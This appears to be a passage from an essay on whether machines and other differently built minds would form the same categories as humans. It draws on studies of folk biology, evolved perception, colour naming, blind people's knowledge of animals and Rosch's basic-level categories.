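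Gelman also finds, in Atran's favour, that people in very different cultures consistently attribute essences to animals, whereas cultures vary in which groups of people they think of in this way. But the beliefs that make up essentialism don't always occur together. First-grade children who learn that a characteristic is inborn don't necessarily conclude that it can't change. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that children could give the answers they do without believing in essences. They need only assume that something causes an animal's typical features, without assuming that one hidden thing causes them all.

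The world explanation accounts less easily for the belief in essences than for the recognition of species. Biologists deny that all members of a species share an inner essence, so people can't have come to agree by discovering one. But the belief is a useful approximation, because members of a species usually inherit similar bodies and behaviour. A machine might adopt it for the same reason, or might learn about inheritance directly and not need it.

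Atran and colleagues conclude that the core of folk biology is "either innate or universally acquired under some minimal but adequate input conditions". If it is innate and people couldn't have acquired it otherwise, a machine might distinguish every species in a forest yet give the generic rank no special role in its reasoning. Human agreement about that rank would then be little evidence about machines. If a general learner can acquire the core, machines with enough of the right data may come to agree with us.

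We could test this by training a machine on the properties of familiar animals, without any human writing, and then giving it a few facts about unfamiliar trees. We could then teach it that one white oak has some hidden property. If it extended the property to other oaks but not to trees in general, that would be good evidence that the American answers don't require an inborn faculty.

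## If evolution fitted the mind to the world, is shared biology still a confound?

If people are born with expectations about living things, natural selection is the obvious source. Human senses and brains evolved among the same sorts of plants, animals and objects that people now classify. So defenders of the world explanation can best answer the confound by granting that people agree because they share a build, and adding that they have this build because of what the world is like.

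### Confound or mediator?

Suppose people who take a certain drug live longer. If rich people are more likely to take it and would live longer anyway, wealth is a confound. But if the drug lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure lengthens life, then blood pressure is a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from the drug to longer life. The drug still works, even though it works by lowering blood pressure. Likewise, if the world shaped human biology and human biology produces human categories, then biology is a mediator, and the categories can still carry information about the world.

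Two hundred thermometers of the same design may all show that a room is at 20 degrees. Their agreement doesn't show that the reading is right, because a carelessly printed scale could make them all wrong in the same way. But if the manufacturer tested the design in melting ice and boiling water, the reading is probably right despite the shared design. Those tests don't show how accurate the design would be in a furnace.

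In the earlier Bayesian example, a differently built learner had a 0.2 chance of forming a category that people share only because of their build. If selection fitted the human build to the world, that chance should be higher. If it rises to 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, a researcher who knows only that cultures agree should give the learner a 0.70 chance of agreeing too, up from 0.50. The researcher can expect more convergence without knowing which explanation of the cultures' agreement is right.

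However, shared biology is a mediator only where selection fitted it to the matter in question. Ten fingers presumably helped human ancestors grip things, but they were not selected for how well ten works as a base for arithmetic.

### Quine's sense of similarity

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the classic version of the reply in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). It concerns induction, or expecting new cases to be like old ones. Someone who falls ill after eating a small red berry has to decide whether to avoid red things, small things, berries, or anything found near a stream. Experience alone can't settle this, because the person needs some sense of which things are similar before learning anything from the berry. Quine concluded that part of this sense is innate.

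Quine then asked why an innate sense of similarity should lead to correct predictions, and gave Darwin's answer. If the sense is heritable, individuals whose comparisons led to better predictions would have tended to survive and leave more descendants. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he says that insofar as our sense of similarity fits nature's regularities, it is presumably a product of natural selection.

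The argument relies on induction to explain why induction works, since biologists arrived at Darwin's theory by induction. That would matter to someone who doubts all induction, but it matters much less here, because both sides accept evolution and disagree only about what it implies for other minds.

Quine also saw a limit to the argument: "Color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." Colour is useful for gathering food because it helps predict which fruit is ripe. But a ruby and a tomato are both red and have little else in common. *Simple Colours* (2009) reports that most philosophers would accept at least the second half of Quine's remark.

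According to Quine, people's standards of similarity change and multiply as they grow up, and science eventually moves away from the "animal sense of similarity" towards standards based on theory. If so, a machine that picks fruit might group things much as untrained people do, but one that does chemistry should end up closer to chemists, who had to overcome some of their innate habits.

Quine was more cautious about natural kinds in his later notes. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine’s Naturalism*, quotes one in which Quine writes, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." In the same note, Quine calls biological species "atypically clean-cut". If he is right, it would be a mistake to treat the close match between bird names and bird species as typical of human categories.

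Boster holds that as living things diversified, the capacity to recognise the order among them "coevolved", so natural selection produced both the birds and the minds that sort them. Atran says something similar of the faculty he proposes. Boster hopes for a comparable account of colour, in which people would agree because of how surfaces reflect sunlight and because their visual system evolved to use that light well.

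His bird studies fit this account, since American students found much of the order among birds they had never seen. But the studies don't show that selection favoured an ability to classify organisms in particular. A visual system that evolved mainly for finding food and avoiding falls might also be good enough to tell a toucan from a hawk.

### Is useful perception accurate?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman rejects the idea that natural selection makes perception accurate. An animal's perceptions affect its survival only through what it does, so he expects selection to favour senses that register how useful things are, whatever those things are really like. He compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful partly because they hide the machine's inner workings. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) introduced "interface games" to test such claims by simulating evolutionary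 competition between different ways of perceiving. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, report that strategies tuned to the true structure of the world routinely lose to strategies tuned to payoff.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with an imaginary frog whose eggs die in water that is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose salinity has eleven levels, with the payoffs below, and the frog can see a pool only as red or green.

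| Salinity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Accurate frog sees | red | red | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | green |
| Egg-tuned frog sees | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | red | red | red |

"Accurate" means only that the colours follow the order of saltiness, so that every red pool is less salty than every green one. The egg-tuned frog's colours are not accurate in this sense, because it sees the freshest and the saltiest pools as the same colour.

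A frog can't distinguish two pools of the same colour, so it picks the colour with the better average payoff. For the accurate frog, red pools average 9.2 and green pools 11. For the egg-tuned frog, red pools average 4 and green pools 17.6. When both colours are available, both frogs choose green, and the egg-tuned frog will leave more offspring even though it confuses fresh water with brine.

This happens because the payoff rises and then falls. If saltier water were always better, a frog tuned to payoff would also rank the pools correctly by saltiness. But where payoffs peak in the middle, Hoffman's model counts against the evolutionary reply. Human biology would still carry information about the world, but mainly about what was good for humans, so a machine with other needs would have no reason to group things the same way.

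### A frog that also has to eat

Berke and colleagues reply that animals have more than one goal. Their frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. Suppose the food in pools 1 to 7 is worth 18, 20, 20, 18, 14, 6 and 4, and the food in the four saltiest, pools 8 to 11, is worth nothing. Each frog knows whether it is looking for food or for somewhere to lay eggs, and can choose a different colour for each goal, but the colours of the pools stay the same whichever goal it has.

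| | Eggs | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate frog | 11.0 | 18.0 | 29.0 |
| Egg-tuned frog | 17.6 | 9.7 | 27.3 |

The egg-tuned frog does badly at feeding because half of its red pools are too salty to contain food. Perceiving only the sum of each pool's value for eggs and for food wouldn't solve the problem, since a hungry frog needs to know where the food is now.

To test this on a larger scale, Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 creatures for 1,500 generations. The creatures began with random perceptual strategies, which were ways of assigning two colours to eleven amounts of a resource. In each generation they made 100 choices, and those with higher total payoffs tended to have more offspring. With a single payoff function, the most common strategy was accurate at the end of only 8 per cent of the simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with five payoff functions,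 to a majority with 200, and to 97 per cent with 2,000. About 99 per cent of the possible strategies are inaccurate, so accurate ones were not common at the start.

A creature also doesn't need hundreds of goals for accurate perception to win, provided its goals differ enough. In simulations with just two payoff functions, accurate perception won 91 per cent of the time when the functions overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. When the functions were almost identical, inaccurate perception won 90 per cent of the time.

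Angelucci et al. reach a similar conclusion in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* by varying the environment. They argue that in a changing environment, accurate information that seems useless can increase an organism's fitness, up to a point.

These models answer Hoffman's within its own framework, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold for every learner. The most important is that perception stays the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption for humans with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals and beliefs can alter perception, and they present their conclusion as conditional on this assumption. The assumption could easily fail for a machine if its designers gave it a separate perceptual system for each task.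 Each system could then be as one-sided as the egg-tuned frog's.

The creature also has to have more goals than dimensions it can perceive. Otherwise, it could devote one dimension to eggs and another to food. The models further assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random from one amount to the next, perceiving the amount would be useless.

People have many goals. Berke and colleagues point out that a person can use a branch as a weapon, firewood, a walking stick or a splint, and conclude that people probably perceive the world very accurately. They accept that Hoffman may be right about an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

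### Accurate minds can still draw different lines

Even if Berke and colleagues are right, accuracy doesn't guarantee shared categories. A frog that divides the pools between levels 2 and 3 is as accurate, by their definition, as one that divides them between 5 and 6, but the two frogs would disagree about the pools at levels 3, 4 and 5. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the simulated creatures ended up dividing the eleven amounts almost evenly. But where the middle falls depends on the range of amounts the creatures encountered and on their goals. Another population, living among saltier pools, could be equally accurate and put the line somewhere else.

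So selection for accuracy gives more reason to expect agreement about order and similarity than about boundaries. The cognitive scientist Edelman, replying to Hoffman and colleagues, accepts that percepts need not resemble objects but argues that they can accurately represent the relations between them, and that evolution should favour percepts that do. Differently built minds might then agree that level 3 is closer to level 4 than to level 9 without sharing any categories. Where the world has a clear gap, as between two species of bird, accurate learners have more reason to draw the boundary in the same place.

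Soil has few such gaps, because its texture and colour vary gradually and largely independently of each other. Boster found that K'ekchi Maya corn farmers sorted soils mainly into "good earth" and "bad earth", according to whether they suited corn. A rice farmer could perceive the same soils just as accurately but sort them differently.

### What did evolution test?

Natural selection shaped human perception through the problems that affected whether human ancestors survived and had children. Those problems mostly involved things big enough to see or handle, in the places where people lived, over periods from a moment to a lifetime. Human perception should therefore be a good guide to fruit, cliffs and large animals. There was much less selection for accuracy about bacteria, galaxies or events that last a millionth of a second. Even among beetles, which people can see, most differences apparently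 went unnamed because the insects are so small.

Atran opens his chapter on biological understanding with Noam Chomsky's remark that the experience that shaped evolution gives no hint of the problems scientists face. People solve such problems, often with instruments and concepts that would have seemed strange to their ancestors. If a machine shares those concepts, it is probably because it has studied the same phenomena.

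*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* argues that the main selective forces in human evolution were social, so human perception is adapted to other experiencing creatures as well as to physical objects. This complicates the reply that evolution fitted the mind to the world, because agreeing with others can be an advantage whether or not they are right. If our ancestors did better when they categorised things as their neighbours did, selection could have made people alike in ways that reveal little about the world beyond people.

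The reply is therefore strongest for a machine whose tasks resemble those of human ancestors. A robot that gathers fruit, crosses rough ground and avoids large animals would benefit from distinguishing many of the things people distinguish, even if nobody teaches it their words. The fact that human senses helped our ancestors survive is hardly relevant to a system that controls a chemical reaction or trades shares thousands of times a second. Most machines will fall in between, and the case for convergence may be good for some of their categories and poor for others.

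Even for the fruit-gathering robot, the evidence comes from a single lineage. The blog post *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* imagines an early biologist who assumes that all crab-shaped animals inherited their shape from a common ancestor. Genetic sequencing could show that several lineages evolved the shape independently, which would be much better evidence that it suits the way crabs live. All humans inherited their sense of similarity from the same ancestors, so their agreement is like the shared shape of crabs from one family. If animals had evolved the same sense of similarity separately, that would be better evidence that it fits the world.

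## What happens to human categories when the eye is different or missing?

If people agree because they share a sense, changing or removing that sense should change what they agree on. Researchers have simulated speakers with different colour vision, trained machines on photographs, and studied people who have never seen. Colour is a good place to start because the world has so few natural colour boundaries that could explain why people agree. Wavelength varies continuously, with no gap between green and blue like the gap between two species of bird.

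### Do languages agree about colour?

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the basic colour words of 20 languages, a category that includes "red" but not "sky blue". They found that languages tend to acquire these words in a similar order, with dark and light first, then red, and green later. The World Color Survey of 1976 to 1980 extended the work to 110 unwritten languages spoken in small, non-industrialised societies. About 24 speakers of each language named the colours of 330 chips, 320 coloured and 10 ranging from black to white.

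The languages differed a good deal, so in 2003 Kay and Terry Regier tested whether they agree more than they would by chance. *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2009) describes how they found the colour that best represents each word, then measured how far it was from the nearest such colour in every other language. The sum of these distances is the *dispersion*, which is low if the representative colours are similar across languages.

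Suppose hue runs round a circle from 0 to 1. One language has words centred at 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80, and another has words centred at 0.15, 0.45 and 0.90. The distances from the first language's words to the nearest words in the second are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The distances in the other direction are the same, so the dispersion, which is the sum of all six distances, is 0.40. If we rotate the second language's words by 0.20, they land at 0.35, 0.65 and 0.10, and the dispersion rises to 0.60.

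Kay and Regier produced 1,000 randomised surveys by rotating the real one in this way. On average, the dispersion in these surveys was 1.14 times that of the real languages, and chance alone would almost never produce a dispersion as low as the real one. We should expect a small ratio, because a language with several colour words will always have one fairly near any given colour, even if the words' positions were random accidents of history.

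In 1978 Kay and Chad McDaniel tried to explain the agreement by proposing that the words for red, green, yellow and blue correspond to the responses of opponent cells. These cells lie between the eye and the cortex and respond in opposite ways to different parts of the spectrum. Later recordings from the cells did not fit the proposal, because the colours that drive them most strongly don't match what people call pure red, green, yellow and blue. The early visual system may still have some influence on colour categories. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013), in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, cite work by Xiao and colleagues that links the common division between warm and cool colours to the contrast between two of the eye's three types of cone.

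### A naming game with two kinds of eye

The 2009 simulation tested whether a much simpler fact about the eye could be enough. The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change in wavelength that a person can detect, and it is smaller in some parts of the spectrum than in others. Baronchelli and colleagues gave this sensitivity curve to simulated people who had no colour words, and let them develop some by playing a game. Each player starts with a single category that covers the whole spectrum. A round goes like this:

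1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer at random and shows them two or more colours, which are never closer together than the just-noticeable difference.
2. The speaker has to refer to one of the colours. If another colour on show falls in the same category, the speaker splits the category and invents new words for the parts.
3. The speaker says the word for the chosen colour's category, and the hearer guesses which colour it means.
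4. Both players revise their vocabularies according to whether the guess was right.

At first the players split the spectrum into many narrow categories, with several competing words for each. The competing words gradually fall out of use, and the remaining words spread to neighbouring categories and merge them into broader ones. After about 10,000 games per player, the members of a population share 10 to 20 colour categories and agree on 90 to 100 per cent of the spectrum. Because the games are random, each population ends up with a different system.

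Some populations had the human curve, and others had a flat curve set at the human average, so they saw differences equally well across the spectrum. The researchers treated each set of 50 populations as a miniature World Color Survey and calculated its dispersion. The average dispersion of the sets with flat curves was about 1.14 times that of the sets with the human curve. Kay and Regier had found the same ratio between randomised and real languages. Changing the population size or the number of colours shown altered the result by no more than 10 per cent.

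This result is striking support for the shared-learner explanation, because the simulated spectrum had no natural divisions and the populations never interacted, yet a shared quirk of eyesight was enough to make their categories alike. It shows that eyesight could produce the agreement found in the survey, but not that it did. The exact match between the two ratios is weaker evidence than it appears, because one compares real languages with rotated copies of themselves and the other compares two kinds of simulated eye. The players saw only hue, whereas people also use lightness, especially in languages with few colour words.

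The 2013 follow-up tested several invented curves. An upside-down version of the human curve fitted the survey somewhat less well. Curves with more peaks and dips made separate populations agree more than the human curve did. So creatures with eyes quite unlike ours could have stronger colour universals than we do, though probably not the same ones. In the middle of the simulated spectrum, categories tended to centre where players with the human curve saw the finest differences, so a species with its sharpest vision elsewhere would presumably centre its categories elsewhere too.

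The human curve also had only a weak influence on any one population. Baronchelli and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations with it and examined the roughly 1,300 that ended up with 14 categories. Most had systems fairly close to the average, but a few were very far from it, because early accidents affected everything that came later. Even a machine with exactly our sensitivity to hue could therefore end up with colour categories that no human language has.

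### Machines that start with human colours

In more recent simulations, the players are neural networks that receive each colour as three coordinates in a space called CIELAB. Distances in this space approximate how different two colours look to people, so the data reflect human vision before the networks learn anything.

In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used pairs of networks arranged in generations. Each new speaker learned from 300 examples of the previous speaker's naming, then played a game in which a listener had to pick the colour the speaker meant. The closer the listener's choice was to that colour in CIELAB space, the higher the reward. Over the generations, the networks' colour systems came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Learning alone or communication alone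 produced this result less clearly.

The same paper shows that usefulness alone does little to determine which colour categories a language has. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial colour systems by placing category centres at random in the colour space, then scored each for efficiency, meaning how well it trades simplicity against accuracy. The artificial systems tended to be more efficient than the human ones, yet 38 per cent of them were unlike any language in the survey. This fits the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since even a space fitted to human vision allows many good systems that no surveyed language uses.

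Learning human words first isn't enough to make machines keep human categories either. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained networks on about 12,400 colour descriptions by English speakers. The networks then played a game in which a speaker used a single word to identify one of three colours for a listener. They communicated well, but the meanings of their words drifted. Human colour categories are roughly *convex*, meaning that if two shades are both green, so are the shades between them. The networks' "green" developed gaps, probably because a speaker and a listener that communicate only with each other can settle on private conventions.

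Zhang and colleagues found that giving each speaker 5 or 30 listeners instead of one made the categories more convex. Showing the networks more examples of rare colour words gave them a larger vocabulary. Combining several listeners with a moderate increase in rare-word examples gave the most human-like results. So the shape of human colour categories may depend partly on people's need to be understood by many others, a factor separate from the eye and the spectrum.

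### Learning colour from photographs

Networks that recognise objects are a better test, because nobody gives them colour distances or colour words. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) took a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They replaced its last layer and left the rest unchanged. They trained the new layer to give a different label to each of, say, six narrow bands of hue, then showed the network the remaining hues and recorded where the label changed.

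They repeated the procedure many times, moving the six bands a little further round the colour circle each time. The borders between labels should have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, but stayed in place if it already had colour categories. The borders mostly stayed in place, and across tests with four to nine bands they marked out about seven categories. The pattern overlapped by 74 per cent with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48 per cent with a simulation of moving borders. Ten people did a similar matching task, and their borders largely agreed with the network's.

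De Vries and colleagues then trained a network of the same design on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. This network didn't divide the colours in a human-like way. The human-like borders therefore seem to have depended on learning to recognise objects, since the photographs and the design didn't produce them on their own. In an abstract for a 2019 talk at the 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision, Conway reports a universal pattern in colour naming that reflects the colours of the objects people care about. These findings give the world explanation some support. The spectrum has no gaps, but the colours of objects are not spread evenly across it, and the same divisions might be useful to a machine that had to recognise the same objects.

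The network wasn't fully independent of humans, though, because the photographs came from cameras designed to reproduce colours for human eyes, and people had chosen the 1,000 kinds of object. A machine that sorted minerals with an ultraviolet sensor would have neither of these links to us.

*Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this study. The researchers asked people in an online survey to judge how similar the colours were in various images, including plain blocks, stripes and ordinary photographs. They then checked whether several networks treated the same images as similar. All the networks predicted people's judgements poorly, including one from the same family as de Vries's that was trained on the same collection of photographs. A much simpler algorithm, which breaks images into patterns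 of different sizes, did better even when it used the same red, green and blue values as the networks. The best of the networks had been trained to copy artistic styles, a task for which colour matters more.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. De Vries and colleagues trained a new layer, which could pick out the network's colour information and ignore the rest. Nadler and colleagues compared the network's full representation of each image, which also includes texture and shape. A network can therefore contain information about human-like colour borders without treating things of the same colour as alike. Nadler's test is more relevant for predicting how a machine will group things when it isn't prompted to use colour.

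### What people born blind know about animals

About one man in twelve of European descent has red-green colour blindness. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with the condition link colours with emotions in much the same way as other people do, whether they see patches of colour or only read the colour words. The paper suggests that they rely more on language and general knowledge than on what they see. People blind from birth provide a stronger test of this idea.

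Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. In the main task, each person read the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers compared how often members of each group put each pair of animals together. The first three rows of the table are correlations. The last row measures how much sighted people used the same few words to describe their piles.

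| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Individual sighted people with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Individual blind people with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

When sorting animals by shape, a blind person agreed with the sighted group nearly as closely as a sighted person did, and the difference was not statistically significant. There was very little agreement on colour. Sighted people sorted the animals into white, pink, black and grey piles, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

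Blind and sighted participants both separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals, but they differed more about the details. When sorting by shape, only the sighted participants separated the gorilla, the bears and the sloth from other land mammals. In a separate task, 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears bigger than cows.

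*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by Kim's team of 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Yet both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and did not expect this of two books. They made the same distinction about things they had never heard of, such as a green gem and a household gadget from an imaginary island. Both groups also explained colours in similar ways. For natural things such as carrots, about a third of each group said that the colour "just is that way", and a similar number described a natural process.

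So blind people can lack a particular fact about colour and still know which kinds of thing have a reliable colour and why. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues found something similar in their 2025 paper, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects would have. Both groups said a fairy-tale book would have more colours than an instruction manual. Their estimates also correlated with other people's ratings of how much being colourful would help each object do its job (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted).

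### Inference or hearsay?

A blind person could learn what a giraffe looks like by remembering what sighted people say about giraffes, or by learning that a giraffe is a large land mammal and working out the rest from general knowledge about mammals.

The table shows that blind and sighted people agreed most about shape, the hardest feature to describe. Blind people knew least about colour, even though sighted people summed up their colour piles in a word or two and nearly all chose the same words. If blind people relied mainly on descriptions, the pattern should have been the reverse, with the most agreement on the features that are easiest to describe.

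Blind participants' mistakes also suggest that they were inferring what animals look like. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks had scales, while three-quarters of sighted participants said they had skin, because the scales are so fine.

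Kim and colleagues admit that the evidence against learning from description isn't conclusive. People may not talk much about the colours of animals. Or a description may be useful only to someone who has felt or seen the property it describes, as the philosopher John Locke argued. A blind person has touched round things and so knows what "round" means, but has nothing similar to attach to "white".

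In a reply to the animal study, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that a listener could learn a good deal about appearance without anyone describing it, because words for similar things tend to occur in similar contexts. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered that people may get more out of text by making inferences, for example from an animal's kind to its shape, or from lions having fur to bears having it.

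Patterns in language seem to explain some other knowledge better. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) reports that many people born blind associate colours with the same adjectives as sighted people do, and that these associations are present in the statistics of word use. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. It is hard to see how they could infer this from general knowledge about red things. Blind people probably use both inference and patterns in language, depending on what there is to learn.

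Both readings have the same weakness when used to judge whether other minds would share our categories. A blind person who infers that an ostrich has wings must first have learned that it is a bird, most likely from people who can see. Language gives blind people access to what others have seen, so their agreement with sighted people can't count as independent evidence. The same problem arises for AI systems that learn from human text, such as the text-only version of GPT-4 whose estimates in Hauptman's study resembled those of both human groups.

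What people learn through language may also affect how they group things less than what they perceive for themselves. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. A machine might likewise use every human colour word correctly but rarely group things by colour.

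We can still learn something about the world from the pattern of agreement. Blind people did well on shape because an animal's kind is a good guide to its shape. Kind is a worse guide to colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. When blind people sorted animals into piles by guessing their colours, the piles correlated modestly with evolutionary relatedness (0.21), while sighted people's piles showed almost no correlation (0.03). So a learner that lacks a sense can often recover properties that go along with many others, like those of Ludwig's jaguar, but will often miss those that vary independently. This is a reason to expect a differently built mind to agree with us about birds more readily than about white things, provided it has another way of finding out which animals are birds.

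Touch can make up for missing sight, at least for things that fit in the hand. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people to represent animals and objects too big to handle, but just as many for objects they could handle. The two groups differed most on animals.

### Category regions in the brain

Brain scans show that some areas respond more to certain broad categories, such as faces, places or living things, than to others. This specialisation does not seem to depend on sight. Kim and colleagues cite several imaging studies that found similar patterns in blind and sighted people, including in parts of the brain that normally process vision. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind also have areas towards the side and back of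 the brain that specialise in living things.

As in the sorting task, blind and sighted people agreed more on the broad division than on the details. The same blind participants differed from sighted people more on how similar two birds were, such as a crow and a dove, than on how similar two places were, such as a swamp and a bay.

The same brain area can be active in two people while doing different things in each. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language. An area that distinguishes animals from places might therefore be responding to shapes in one person and to the meanings of words in another.

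Even if the areas do the same job, the scans can't show why they exist. People may inherit a brain ready to treat living things as special, which would be a shared-learner explanation like Atran's. Or animals and places may differ so much in how they sound, feel and behave that any brain would learn to tell them apart without sight, as the world explanation predicts. Blind people may also have learned the division from everyone around them. All three explanations fit the evidence, because people born blind have the same genes, hands, hearing and needs as everybody else, and grow up hearing the same language. To separate the explanations, we would need a learner that couldn't see and had never learned anything from those who can.

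## Why do people say "chair" and not "furniture" or "armchair"?

The same object can be an armchair, a chair and a piece of furniture, so two people could agree that all three categories apply yet disagree about which one to use. In practice people rarely disagree, and they usually say "chair". Psychologists call the level of "chair" the *basic level*, the broader level of "furniture" *superordinate*, and the narrower level of "armchair" *subordinate*. If people use the basic level because of how the world is, rather than how human minds are built, a differently built mind might use it too.

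In the classic study, *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued that features come in bundles. A creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than one with fur, and something that looks like a chair is more likely to be good for sitting on than something that looks like a cat. They were arguing against the view, which they quote from Leach, that a child first perceives the world as a continuum and then learns from others how to divide it up.

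### What do all chairs have in common?

In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of things from nine hierarchies, one of which runs from furniture to chair to kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In the second experiment, another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using these things. A movement counted if at least four students mentioned the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the sequence.

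The table gives the average number of shared attributes and movements for four of the hierarchies.

| | Attributes: superordinate | Basic | Subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

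After the judges' corrections, furniture in general had no attributes left, while the basic-level categories of chair, table and lamp had an average of seven each. Subordinate categories, such as kitchen chair and floor lamp, added less than one more. The pattern is weaker for vehicles, where the basic level added more than ten attributes and the subordinate level added about five.

The third experiment used pictures instead of words. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of 64 objects, four from each of 16 basic categories, and scaled them to the same size. They laid one outline over another and compared the area that both covered with the area that only one covered. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic category, such as two cars, overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category, such as a car and a motorcycle. Objects from the same subordinate category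 overlapped even more, but this increase was much smaller.

In the fourth experiment, students tried to identify shapes made by averaging two outlines. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students gave the right basic name for 25 of the 32 shapes on average. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a shirt and a shoe, students chose the right superordinate category, out of eight, for only 11 of 32. They did no better than chance when they could recognise neither of the original objects. People therefore seem able to recognise the average shape of a chair, but not of furniture in general.

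People's choice of words followed the same pattern. When students named pictures of 54 objects, they used the basic name in nearly 99 per cent of their answers, even when the set included two kinds of chair. They did so although they knew the superordinate names and most of the subordinate ones. Three-year-olds also used basic names in all but one of 270 answers. Rosch and colleagues checked American Sign Language too. Outside the biological hierarchies, it had consistent signs for 90 per cent of the basic categories they checked, but for only 33 per cent of the superordinate ones and 8 per cent of the subordinate ones.

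### The chair or the sitter?

Some of these measures depend on people much more than others do. The overlap of outlines depends mostly on the objects, since a computer calculated it from tracings, but the researchers used front views of furniture and side views of vehicles because students imagined them that way. The result for averaged shapes depends on human eyesight as well as the objects, because a person has to recognise each shape.

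The movements depend directly on the human body. People bend their knees and lower their weight onto a chair, but a robot on wheels does neither. The attribute lists depend on the body only partly. For chairs, they include "comfortable" and "holds people", but also "legs" and "wood".

Rosch and colleagues accepted that the structure they found depends partly on the observer. They pointed out that dogs can smell things that people can't and have different bodies for using objects, so the world must have a different structure for a dog. But they denied that an observer can invent this structure: "Humans can only ignore or exaggerate correlational structures." On this view, a machine would have to find its categories among real correlations, but its sensors and body would determine which ones it could find.

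Parts may help explain why looks and use point to the same level. According to Tanaka and Taylor's *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991), Tversky and Hemenway found in 1984 that people mention parts mainly at the basic level. At the subordinate level, people tend to describe a part instead of just naming it. For example, they might say that dogs have ears, but that a particular breed has floppy ears. When Tanaka and Taylor asked people about dogs and birds, 14 per cent of the parts mentioned at the basic level came with such a description, compared with 78 per cent at the subordinate level.

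A chair's seat affects its outline and is also the part that people sit on. So when two objects have the same parts, people can often recognise them by the same shape and use them with the same movements. A machine that only weighs furniture for a removal firm can't detect seats and doesn't need to, so it might do better to group a heavy armchair with a heavy table.

### How useful is a category?

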